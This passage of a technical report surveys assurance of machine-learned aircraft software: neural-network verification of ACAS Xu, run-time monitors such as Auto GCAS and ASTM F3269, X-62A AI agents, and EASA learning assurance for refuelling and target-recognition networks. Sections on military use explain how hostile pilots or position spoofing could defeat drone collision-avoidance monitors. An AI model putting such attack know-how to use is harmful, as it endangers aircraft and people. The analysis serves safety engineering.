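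| 3 and 4: never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice within one region | 1 each | proved | 89 hours |
| 7: no strong turn with large vertical separation | 1 | no answer | not given |
| 8: after a weak left, only "clear of conflict" or weak left with large vertical separation | 1 | false | 11 hours |

The researchers accepted the failures of property 2 because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Property 8 revealed a real disagreement between a network and the table, and they planned to retrain the network.

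The checks that finished took about ten days of computing. Such checks are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu checks within a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The overall winner usually needed a few seconds at most, partly because it ran on a graphics processor.

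Some competing tools gave wrong or unsupported answers on the same checks, so an authority also needs a reason to trust the tool. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to confirm. The competition's organisers eventually want tools to produce a proof that other software can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how to shorten such proofs and uses the ACAS Xu networks as one of its tests. With a checkable proof, one authority could verify another's result without trusting its tool or repeating the search.

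### Correct advice and avoided collisions

Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice at one moment. An aircraft receives new advice every second and moves in between, so a series of individually reasonable turns could still end in a collision.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) tested the whole control loop. The search started from collisions and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier situations in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. If it reached a situation in which the two aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, a complete path to a collision existed.

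Bak and Tran found collisions even with perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They could prove safety only for a version that rounded its inputs, and only with tighter limits on the drone's speed. Their findings apply to the early networks, not the standardised tables, but they show that the ten properties guarantee little about collisions.

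The properties may also be wrong. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked the ten properties against the five lookup tables and found that four fail on at least one table. Either the tables give bad advice in those situations or the properties specify the wrong behaviour. Someone with operational experience has to decide which, and a civil controller and a military pilot may disagree.

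Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of situations where the tables' advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it was to turn. A high average score can hide this problem because most situations need no action. Boniol and colleagues' tables cover about 450 million situations in total, more than the table Julian and colleagues compressed, so some of the mismatch may come from training the networks on an earlier version.

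### Exact ways to shrink the table

Two studies from 2026 suggest that designers may not have to accept such errors. Boniol and colleagues turned each table into a binary decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation in which identical branches are merged. The five diagrams take up about 12 MB instead of 4,700 MB and give the same advice as the tables in every stored situation. However, they do not contain the scores needed to combine several intruders or to average over uncertain sensor readings as in the small encounter above.

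The other approach keeps a neural network and corrects its errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared a network with the table in every stored situation and saved the correct advice wherever the two disagreed. In flight, the system checks this small table of corrections first. The best networks alone gave the correct advice in at least 97 per cent of the stored situations; with the corrections, they did so in all of them.

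Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested this on open-source stand-ins for the real system. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes these stand-ins as notional examples inspired by early ACAS X versions. The full system has up to 10,000 times as many situations, so it is uncertain whether the approach would fit into the 512 MB of a current flight computer. The guarantee also covers only the stored situations, not those between them.

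ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case for learning assurance because the table serves as the specification. A certification authority does not have to interpret the network if it can compare every answer with the correct one in the table. The landing-site network from the first section has no such table.

### What both users can share

Proofs are the easiest evidence to share between users, because a table gives the same turn command in a given situation whoever owns the drone. A proof holds for another user if the software is the same version and the situation lies within the range the proof covers. The early networks covered speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, or about 710 knots. Some fighters fly faster, so a proof for that range would not cover encounters with them at those speeds.

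Flight tests of equipment, such as those measuring how accurately a radar tracks an approaching aircraft, can also count as evidence for both civil and military users. The algorithm description reproduced by GlobalSpec includes changes made after flight tests and simulations. Results on how a drone responds to an advisory transfer less easily because the response depends on the aircraft, the radio link and the remote pilot. A military drone flown over a slow satellite link therefore needs its own response figures. Stroeve and Kroon used delays of 1 second for an automatic response and 12 seconds for a slow pilot. Two drones approaching head-on at 120 and 140 knots close by about 130 metres in 1 second and 1.6 km in 12 seconds.

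Simulations need more care. The usual measure of a collision avoidance system is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near-collision with the system ÷ chance without it

A risk ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine in ten near-collisions. Julian and colleagues did not report the chance of a near-collision without a system, so their results can be used to compare the networks with the table but not to calculate a risk ratio.

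The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft approach each other, which researchers usually fit to radar recordings of real traffic. The overall risk is an average across encounter types, weighted by how common each type is. In an invented example with two types, the intruder either flies steadily or turns late towards the drone, and the chance of a near-collision without the system is 1 in 100 for both. With the system, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000 if the intruder flies steadily but stays at 1 in 100 if it turns late.

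In civil traffic, 1 per cent of intruders might turn late. The chance with the system is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

and the risk ratio is 0.02. Near a military exercise, the share might be 30 per cent, which gives

0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003

and a risk ratio of about 0.3. The same system now lets through 15 times as many near-collisions per encounter, although nobody has changed a line of code.

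An authority can still reuse the civil simulations in this example if the developer reports results separately for each type, because it only has to replace the weights, which takes minutes. If the developer publishes only an average, the authority has to rerun the simulations.

Some proofs may also need new weights for how often each situation occurs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property, which is more informative than a yes or no. That probability depends on the weights, so limits calculated for civil traffic may be wrong for military flying.

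### Where civil encounters stop being a guide

New weights cannot help with encounters that the civil simulations never included. Military flying has at least three of these.

Military aircraft may switch off their transponders, the devices that answer radar and other aircraft with an identity and altitude. In Stroeve and Kroon's simulations, ACAS Xu uses an intruder's transponder to measure its distance and direction. Even then, the direction has a typical error of 12 degrees, or about 1 km to the side at 5 km. If the intruder's transponder is off, the drone has to find the intruder with its own radar or camera. EUROCAE's standard allows a wide range of sensors, so the tables might stay the same, but the user would need new evidence that the tracking is good enough.

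If the drone switches off its own transponder, other aircraft may not detect it. The drone also can't exchange the messages that let two aircraft agree on complementary manoeuvres, such as one climbing while the other descends. Simulations that assumed this coordination would overstate the safety of these flights.

Formation flight conflicts with the system's basic purpose. The early work defines a near-collision as two aircraft at the same height less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Two drones flying in formation 300 feet apart at the same height would always meet that definition, and the system would try to separate them. An operator could set it to ignore the other members of the formation, but would then have to show that it still reacts to all other aircraft and that the formation has another way to avoid collisions.

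The hardest case is a pilot who wants to hit the drone or drive it off course. ACAS Xu models an intruder that moves with some randomness, not one that reacts to the drone on purpose. In the small encounter above, the drone waits when the gap is 1 and two decisions are left, because the gap shrinks only one time in ten. Suppose a hostile pilot closes it eight times in ten and behaves normally afterwards. The true cost of waiting is then

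0.8 × 290 + 0.2 × 90 = 250

compared with 108 for turning at once, if the turn works as well as before. The table is a correct solution to a problem that no longer exists.

Such a pilot could also find out in advance which approach makes the drone turn left, because EUROCAE sells the first volume of the standard to non-members for 630 euros and the standard comes with working software. False position reports might have the same effect without an aircraft present. A public standard makes civil assurance easier because outsiders can check it, but it also lets opponents predict how a military drone will react. The military user therefore has to test against opponents who know the logic, and will probably classify the results.

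Stroeve and Kroon found that two drones using ACAS Xu can get stuck, repeatedly turning away from each other and back towards their routes without ever reaching their destinations, partly because the system ignores where each aircraft intends to go. An opponent might therefore be able to disrupt a drone's flight without coming close to it. They propose an alternative in which aircraft share their planned routes, which avoided the problem in their simulations. Delivery drones could easily share routes, but a military drone on a reconnaissance flight is unlikely to send its route to every aircraft nearby.

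ACAS Xu can still be useful to armed forces. In peacetime, a military drone crossing civil airspace with its transponder on meets much the same traffic as a civil drone, so most of the civil evidence should apply to that part of the flight. An authority could accept that evidence for transit and, for the exercise area, either ask for separate evidence or keep other traffic away.

### Collision avoidance learned by trial and error

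Some developers want drones to learn to avoid collisions through reinforcement learning. The software tries manoeuvres in a simulator, receives a reward for good outcomes and gradually favours the actions that earn more. ACAS Xu is also based on numerical penalties, but its designers specified the probabilities and computed a score for every stored situation. Reinforcement learning can handle problems with too many variables for a table, such as avoiding several intruders that change course unpredictably.

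An annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) includes this method as a use case for drones facing non-cooperative intruders, and lists opponents among the people the method could affect. It warns that simulated data may not represent real conditions and that the system may be unreliable when conditions are unpredictable. Both problems are worse in military use, because developers can compare their simulator with recordings of civil traffic but have few recordings of hostile pilots attacking drones.

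The exact methods described above do not work here because there is no table of right answers. Without one, an authority cannot check the network's advice in every situation or build a corrective table. It can still ask for proofs of particular properties, but larger networks are much harder to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has about 3,000. On a set of image networks that the 2026 competition's organisers had chosen partly for difficulty, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 checks.

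The crew may not know what the drone will do either, because according to the annex it can be hard to show the operator the whole avoidance path in advance. STANAG 4671 does not cover such unpredictable flight, so an applicant would have to propose its own requirements. These might include a simple monitor that takes over when another aircraft comes too close.

The choice of reward also affects what civil and military users can share. The European Defence Agency suggests that developers could include shorter missions as a goal. In the small encounter, raising the penalty for a turn from 60 to 90 made the drone wait, and a reward for speed would also make a learned system more likely to wait. A military version trained this way would be a different system from the civil one, even with the same network design and simulator, and its developers would have to repeat the safety tests.

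The simulator may therefore be the most useful thing to share. A military authority can take a civil developer's simulator, add hostile intruders and silent transponders, and rerun the tests. A civil authority could likewise adapt a military simulator and rerun the tests, but the military would probably have to remove its models of enemy tactics first.

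## Automatic ground collision avoidance: from fighter jets to civil drones

Since 2014, F-16 pilots have flown with a monitor that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed this Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), according to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). NASA then adapted it for small drones and light aeroplanes, so in this case the evidence moved from military to civil use. The same design can also limit what machine-learned software does with an aircraft.

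### How the F-16 avoids the ground

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio from another jet. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

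The system carries a digital map of terrain heights. Throughout the flight, it calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment, with a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. It compares this path with the terrain ahead plus a safety buffer. The pilot keeps control until the path is no longer clear. The system then flies the manoeuvre and hands control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

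The system waits this long deliberately. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers chose a margin of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a pull-up could still avoid the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time. An alert pilot would already have pulled up before reaching that margin, so an automatic pull-up within it should not annoy anyone.

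The designers ranked their requirements in an order that puts preventing collisions last.

| Priority | Examples from Hobbs and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | no recovery during air refuelling, at very low speed or after a supporting subsystem has failed; the pilot can interrupt |
| 2. Do not interfere | no recovery during landing; the pilot can switch the system off |
| 3. Prevent collisions | recover when the predicted path meets the terrain plus buffer; stop as soon as the aircraft will clear it |

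The order makes sense because the system can't protect anyone if pilots switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do that.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. The difference may be an F-22 pilot saved in June 2020. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that Lockheed Martin counts this pilot separately from 11 F-16 pilots.

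AFRL also states that flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The list of saves cannot confirm the second figure, because it leaves out the occasions when the system failed or the pilot had switched it off. According to Air Force figures in Popular Science, all active F-22s, nearly all F-35As and about two-thirds of F-16s have the system. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system in April 2026, as Teichmann (2026) notes in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

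### A version for small drones and light aeroplanes

NASA flew a miniature version on a small research drone in May 2012. The software ran on a smartphone linked to the drone's autopilot and consistently made the drone pull up or turn sharply away from mountains, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012). Tech Briefs reports later demonstrations on a Cirrus SR22, a single-engined light aeroplane.

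The civil versions kept the three priorities, the comparison of a predicted path with a map, and algorithms derived from the military programmes. Engineers had to replace the model of how the aircraft flies and the recovery manoeuvre. A certified autopilot in a light aeroplane generally commands less than 2 g. Because 1 g only holds the aircraft up, a 2 g pull provides a quarter of the upward acceleration of a 5 g pull, and the aircraft loses about four times as much height before it levels out. The recovery therefore has to start earlier, which risks more needless activations. To address this, NASA designed the system to predict several escape paths, such as a straight climb and climbing turns to either side, and to wait until only one remained.

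*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports on 53 flights with NASA's software connected to a commercial autopilot. The project team included test pilots and engineers who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems. The aeroplane avoided the terrain when the team recreated real accidents, and the system rarely activated needlessly. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

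A larger evaluation was less favourable on needless activations. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, simulated a Cessna 172 in more than 60,000 randomly generated situations, and the system prevented a crash in 98.45 per cent of them. Many of the failures happened near stalling speed in very mountainous terrain. They then ran the software on recordings of more than 8,000 real Cessna flights near Los Angeles, and in 34 per cent of these it would have taken over needlessly at least once, usually close to an airport. NASA had already blocked activations around runways, which in one month's recordings raised the share of flights with no activations from 40 to 66 per cent.

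Light aeroplanes spend much of their time taking off, landing and practising both, and the fighter's service record offers little guidance on that kind of flying. Engineers working on the civil version learned from the military experience what to build and which mistakes to avoid, but they had to measure the system's performance again.

They also needed civil failure limits. LeClair and colleagues, whose work the Federal Aviation Administration sponsored but has not adopted as policy, propose that errors that create a new danger of collision should occur less than once in 100,000 hours of cruising flight. An invented example shows why this limit matters. Suppose pilots without the system fly into the ground once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails to save 1.5 per cent of them. Suppose also that its own errors occur at the proposed limit and one in ten ends in a crash. The risk ratio, which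 the previous section used for ACAS Xu, is then

(1.5 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶) ÷ 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.12.

If every error ended in a crash, the ratio would be slightly above 1, and the aeroplane would be safer without the system. Most errors do not end in a crash because the pilot notices the mistake and disconnects the autopilot. LeClair and colleagues base their proposal for development assurance level C on this pilot response and on an autopilot that limits every command it receives. A drone has no pilot on board to intervene, so its manufacturer could not simply adopt the argument for level C.

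### The rule for switching

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a complex function during flight and replaces its output when a safety limit is near. The complex function can be a pilot or a neural network.

The mathematics starts with the set A of allowed states, such as every combination of height and speed in which the drone is at least 10 metres above the ground. Being in A is not enough. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet. The monitor therefore uses a smaller safe set S, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft in A:

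S = { x : φ(t; x) ∈ A for all t ≥ 0 }

Here x is the present state and φ(t; x) is the state after the backup has flown the aircraft for a time t. The switching rule, in the form given by *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), is

if x⁺ ∈ S, use the complex function's command; otherwise, use the backup's command,

where x⁺ is the predicted state one time step later if the aircraft obeys the complex function.

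Take a drone over flat ground with a backup that can slow its descent by 5 metres per second every second. From a descent rate v, it loses v² ÷ (2 × 5) metres before it levels out. With a 10-metre buffer, a state at height h is safe if

h − v² ÷ 10 ≥ 10.

The drone is at 75 metres, a neural network is commanding a steady descent at 20 metres per second, and the monitor checks once a second.

| Height now | Predicted height in 1 second | Height lost in recovery | Lowest point if the backup starts then | Decision |
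|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 55 m | 40 m | 15 m | network keeps control |
| 55 m | 35 m | 40 m | below ground | backup takes over now |

The backup starts at 55 metres and levels the drone out at 15, above the buffer. If the switch took half a second, the drone would fall another 10 metres first and level out at only 5, so the designer has to include such delays in the prediction.

No formula this short works over real hills, so Auto GCAS calculates the recovery path in flight. It also completes the recovery before it gives control back. Without such a rule, a network that was still commanding a descent could cause control to switch rapidly back and forth.

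### The ASTM standard

The standards organisation ASTM International turned this design into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The revised *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes the parts in the table. The last column applies them to the descending drone.

| Part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | does the job, without full assurance | network that chooses the descent |
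| Input manager | checks data for errors and contradictions | compares satellite height with air pressure |
| Safety monitor | detects that a limit is near | predicts the recovery path |
| Recovery function | keeps the aircraft safe | levels out and climbs |
| Switch | passes on exactly one command | connects network or backup to the controls |

The standard's first worked example is ground collision avoidance, in which the human pilot is the complex function. Even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

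The designer must also work out the system's coverage:

D = D_R ∩ D_M

D_R contains all the conditions in which at least one recovery function is known to work, and D_M contains those in which a monitor can detect the problem. The aircraft may use the complex function only in conditions that belong to both sets. If the drone's map ends at a national border and its backup needs an airspeed of at least 15 metres per second, the network may not fly the drone beyond that border or below that speed.

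F3269 does not set one assurance level for every aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to write the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and backup need the level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a bad command from the network could crash the drone into a crowd and the authority requires level B, the monitor, switch and backup must meet level B, but the network itself can have a lower level.

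### What this buys for learned functions

The manufacturer now needs conventional evidence for a small program that predicts a path and compares it with a limit, and no longer has to trace a safety requirement through millions of learned numbers. It can also retrain the network without verifying that program again, which ASTM lists as a benefit.

The network's behaviour still affects the risk, though. In simplified form,

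crash rate = rate of takeovers × chance that the monitor or backup fails in a takeover.

If the network needs a takeover once in 100 hours and the protection fails once in 100,000 takeovers, the crash rate is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. This just meets EASA's 2025 limit for catastrophic failures in a SAIL V operation. With the same monitor and backup, a retrained network that needs a takeover every hour would have a crash rate 100 times the limit. An authority that allows retraining without a new approval should therefore also limit the rate of takeovers. F3269 warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed function.

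The calculation also requires the network and the monitor to fail independently. If both use the same satellite receiver, a wrong position can cause the dangerous command and hide it from the monitor, even if they run on separate computers.

Run-time assurance works best where engineers can express the danger as a height, speed, distance or boundary. Some functions have no simple monitor. For example, a monitor would have to recognise people to check that the landing-site network from the first section had not chosen a place with people on it, and that is the problem the network was meant to solve. A monitor could keep the drone inside a list of surveyed sites, but somebody would still have to make sure those sites were empty.

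A change of role also affects the evidence needed, as it did for Daher's automatic landing function. In an F-16 or a Cessna, the system backs up a trained pilot, but when it supervises a neural network instead, it may be the main reason for believing that the aircraft is safe.

### The X-62A: learned software in a fighter

The US Air Force has tested this division of labour on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that its Test Pilot School modified to run experimental control software. In December 2022, learned agents (programs trained to choose manoeuvres) flew it against simulated opponents. In 2023, they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

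The X-62A's "safety trips" system monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they added machine learning in 2022. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the machine-learning agents independently. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes how these protections can be layered in a formation-flying test. A run-time monitor bounds the neural network, the safety trips act as a second switch, and the safety pilot backs up both.

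This arrangement let the engineers swap one agent for another in minutes and fly an updated agent within hours, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that they reprogrammed it nearly every day. Under ordinary civil rules, each change to such software would lead to new reviews and tests. On the X-62A, a monitor two decades older than the agents remained valid while everything it monitored changed, which is good practical support for the main claim behind F3269.

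The flights provide much less evidence about the agents themselves. The safety pilots never had to disconnect them during the dogfights, but even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, the rule of three would show only that disconnection is needed on fewer than about one flight in seven. That limit is far too high to justify approving an aircraft without a pilot.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that flew on the X-62A in September 2024 with a human pilot in the loop. The filter uses control barrier functions, which change a dangerous command only as much as necessary instead of switching to a complete backup. *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports a later test in which Lockheed Martin and the school's students flew an AI agent trained to evade missiles. They also tried algorithms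 that check whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation.

### Combat aircraft without a safety pilot

In July 2023, learned agents also flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. Thomas (2024), in a presentation on the tests by the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, describes two of the aircraft's protections. One disables the agent if the aircraft exceeds a speed or altitude limit, and the other limits the agent's commands. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents, so the testers could not assume that they would work together safely. Before the first flight, the testers analysed the hazards of combining them.

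The Air Force wants more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside its fighters. By February 2026 the programme had entered weapons integration testing, according to the Air Force Safety Center. The monitor must account for weapons because an aircraft that still carries its bombs is heavier and climbs less well. If it followed a recovery path calculated for an empty aircraft, it could hit a hillside.

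The X-62A has flown in only some of the conditions these aircraft will face. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's flights did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. A monitor designed for a test range is most likely to make errors in those conditions.

### When climbing is dangerous

When a civil drone has uncertain data about its surroundings, it can usually climb, circle or land. In combat, a drone may be flying low behind a ridge because radar and missiles cover the sky above. If the monitor makes it climb, it avoids the ridge but may be shot down, and if it lands, the enemy could capture it.

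In F3269's terms, the climb is no longer a valid recovery function there, so D_R shrinks, which reduces the coverage. The designer can add another recovery, such as a turn along the valley, but must show that it works and that the monitor can select it in time. The F-16 has a milder version of this problem. Its pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection.

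Civil and military users may also have different priorities. Hook and colleagues describe NASA's wider control software as putting human safety first, then avoiding damage to property, and then completing the mission. Over empty ground, an air force might accept losing an uncrewed aircraft to complete an important mission, ranking the mission above the aircraft but still below human safety. Over a town at home, a military drone should follow the civil order.

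One aircraft could carry both sets of recoveries and use the civil one in peacetime. F3269 allows several recovery functions if the monitor has clear rules for choosing between them. The setting that switches between civil and combat modes would need the same assurance as the monitor, because a drone in combat mode over a city might not climb when it should.

### When someone deceives the monitor

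Auto GCAS depends on satellite navigation and its terrain map, so an attacker who falsifies the drone's position can make it fail even if the monitor's code has no errors. If the attacker shifts the apparent position by a kilometre, the monitor may use map data for a flat valley while the drone approaches a ridge. The same attack can make the drone climb to avoid a hill that is not in its path, perhaps into view of a missile battery.

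The input manager in F3269 offers some protection because it can reject impossible values and compare independent sensors, for example by checking a radar altimeter's height reading against the map. These checks work well for detecting broken sensors, which often give obviously wrong readings. But an attacker can change the reported position slowly and choose terrain where the heights still match, so tests with random sensor faults give an authority little evidence of how the system handles deliberate deception.

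Jamming of satellite navigation creates a different problem. The F-16 system must not start a recovery after a subsystem it needs has failed, which is sensible when a pilot is looking out of the window. On a drone flown by a neural network, the same rule would remove the protection and leave the network in control. Under F3269's coverage rule, the drone would have to stop using the network as soon as the monitor could no longer work, and switch to a conventional backup that does not need satellites.

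An attacker can also force the drone towards the ground without interfering with its sensors, for example by making it dodge. If this raises the need for takeovers from once every 100 hours to ten times an hour, the crash rate in the earlier example rises a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. The civil evidence for the monitor and backup may still hold for each takeover, but the military authority needs its own estimate of how often an opponent can cause one.

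## Machine learning for aerial refuelling and target recognition: a civil process tried on military systems

Run-time assurance limits what a learned function can do to an aircraft, but it provides little evidence about the function itself. Learning assurance, which EASA developed for civil aircraft, is meant to provide that evidence. In 2025, engineers at Airbus Defence and Space applied it to two hypothetical military systems to see whether the civil process would fit: a neural network that helps a tanker find the aircraft it is refuelling, and another that recognises military targets from a drone. Because the systems are hypothetical, *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) offers sample requirements but no test results.

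### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. On the way down, they split the requirements for an aircraft into smaller ones until somebody can write code for each. On the way up, they test the code, then the system and then the aircraft against the requirements at the same level. In a 2020 report, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft, added a second V for the machine-learned part, making a W. EASA then built the process into its guidance on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024.

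For the refuelling network, the process would run as follows:

1. Requirements: the team states what the network must do, which is to detect the receiver (the aircraft taking fuel) in a camera image and draw a box around it. An ordinary safety assessment sets the development assurance level.
2. Operational design domain: the team lists the conditions the network must handle, such as aircraft types, lighting, backgrounds and the angle between the two aircraft.
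3. Data management: the team works out how many images of each condition it needs, collects or generates them, and divides them into separate sets for training and testing.
4. Training: the team chooses a type of network and a measure of error, trains the network, and records its structure and settings.
5. First verification: the team checks the data against the data requirements and tests the network on images it has never seen, including difficult ones.
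6. Implementation: engineers turn the trained network into software or hardware for the aircraft, using established civil standards such as DO-178C.
7. Second verification: they check that the version on the aircraft's computer still performs like the trained one, and then test the whole system.

The second verification is necessary because teams train networks on large computers on the ground and run them on much smaller ones in the air. If engineers round the network's numbers to save memory, for example, the box around the receiver might shift by a few pixels. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that checks on individual pieces of software or hardware cannot establish that the network in the aircraft matches the trained one, so engineers have to compare the two after putting the pieces together.

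Learned functions also need a different way to judge whether testing was thorough. With conventional software, testers check that their tests run every relevant part of the code, because a line that never ran could contain an undetected error. In a neural network, one image exercises every unit to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage and show almost nothing. Under the W-shaped process, testers instead assess how well the test images cover the operational design domain.

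A mistake in defining the domain therefore affects the data, the training and both verifications. Developers have had little help with this step. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA's guidance makes the domain central without explaining how to define one, and proposes a method. There has been more work on the data. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a research project that assessed tools for judging whether data are representative and whether a network will perform as well on new inputs as on its training data.

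### Draft rules and a late standard

Civil applicants do not yet have final rules for any of this. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and covers AI that assists people or works alongside them.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace expected in 2026, is meant to adapt the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. In September, Ryan still described it as a future step.

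EASA has updated its guidance faster. In June 2026, it released a proposed third issue for comment (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent. Advanced automation is closer to how many drones fly, but the draft is guidance, not a rule.

Much of the engineering detail is supposed to come from an industry standard that EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International are writing together, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a committee meeting planned for 7 December.

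The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that engineers train in advance on labelled examples and then freeze, and only where the safety assessment calls for level C or below. The landing-site network from the first section could need level B, which would exclude it. The first issue will also leave out information security and human factors. EUROCAE plans a separate report on information security by the end of 2026 and one on reinforcement learning by the middle of 2027.

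European and American regulators also disagree about what evidence matters most. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries the draft concentrates on how a team develops a network and pays too little attention to the finished product. The FAA wants measurements of the network that will fly, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The agency has already agreed a means of compliance for one small network, made by Collins Aerospace, which recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. That function is level D, and the network received no concessions for being a small part of a larger system.

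The FAA's preference could suit military users, because a record of the development process includes the training data, which an air force may have classified. An authority that cannot see those data can still test the finished network on its own images, but it will find it harder to judge whether the training covered the whole domain.

### The refuelling network: level D

Airbus already has a certified system that automatically steers a tanker's boom, the rigid pipe that carries fuel to the receiving aircraft. In the study, a network improves the system by finding the receiver against complicated backgrounds. The safety assessment gives the network level D, on the basis that a failure would have no more than minor effects.

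That grade is plausible only if something else stops the boom from hitting the receiver's canopy when the network outputs a wrong box. On a crewed tanker, that safeguard could be the refuelling operator or another part of the boom system. If an air force put the same network on an unmanned tanker with nobody watching, the assessment would have to start again, as it did for Daher's automatic landing function.

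The table shows how de Cacqueray and colleagues turn two broad requirements into instructions for collecting images.

| System requirement | More detailed requirement | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Work in clear and cloudy skies | Work on cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons | 25% each |
| Detect F-15s and F-16s | Detect the receiver in any part of the image | 30% only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both, 10% neither |

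This restores some of the traceability that neural networks lose. An assessor can start from "cloudy skies", find the images that represent them and look up how the network performed on those images, but still can't trace the condition into the network itself.

The quotas apply to the training set and to most of the sets used for checking. The team keeps a separate set for robustness tests, because the network must also work in different types of cloud and when the boom partly or completely hides the receiver. No image may appear in more than one set, since a network could otherwise score well by memorising images from training.

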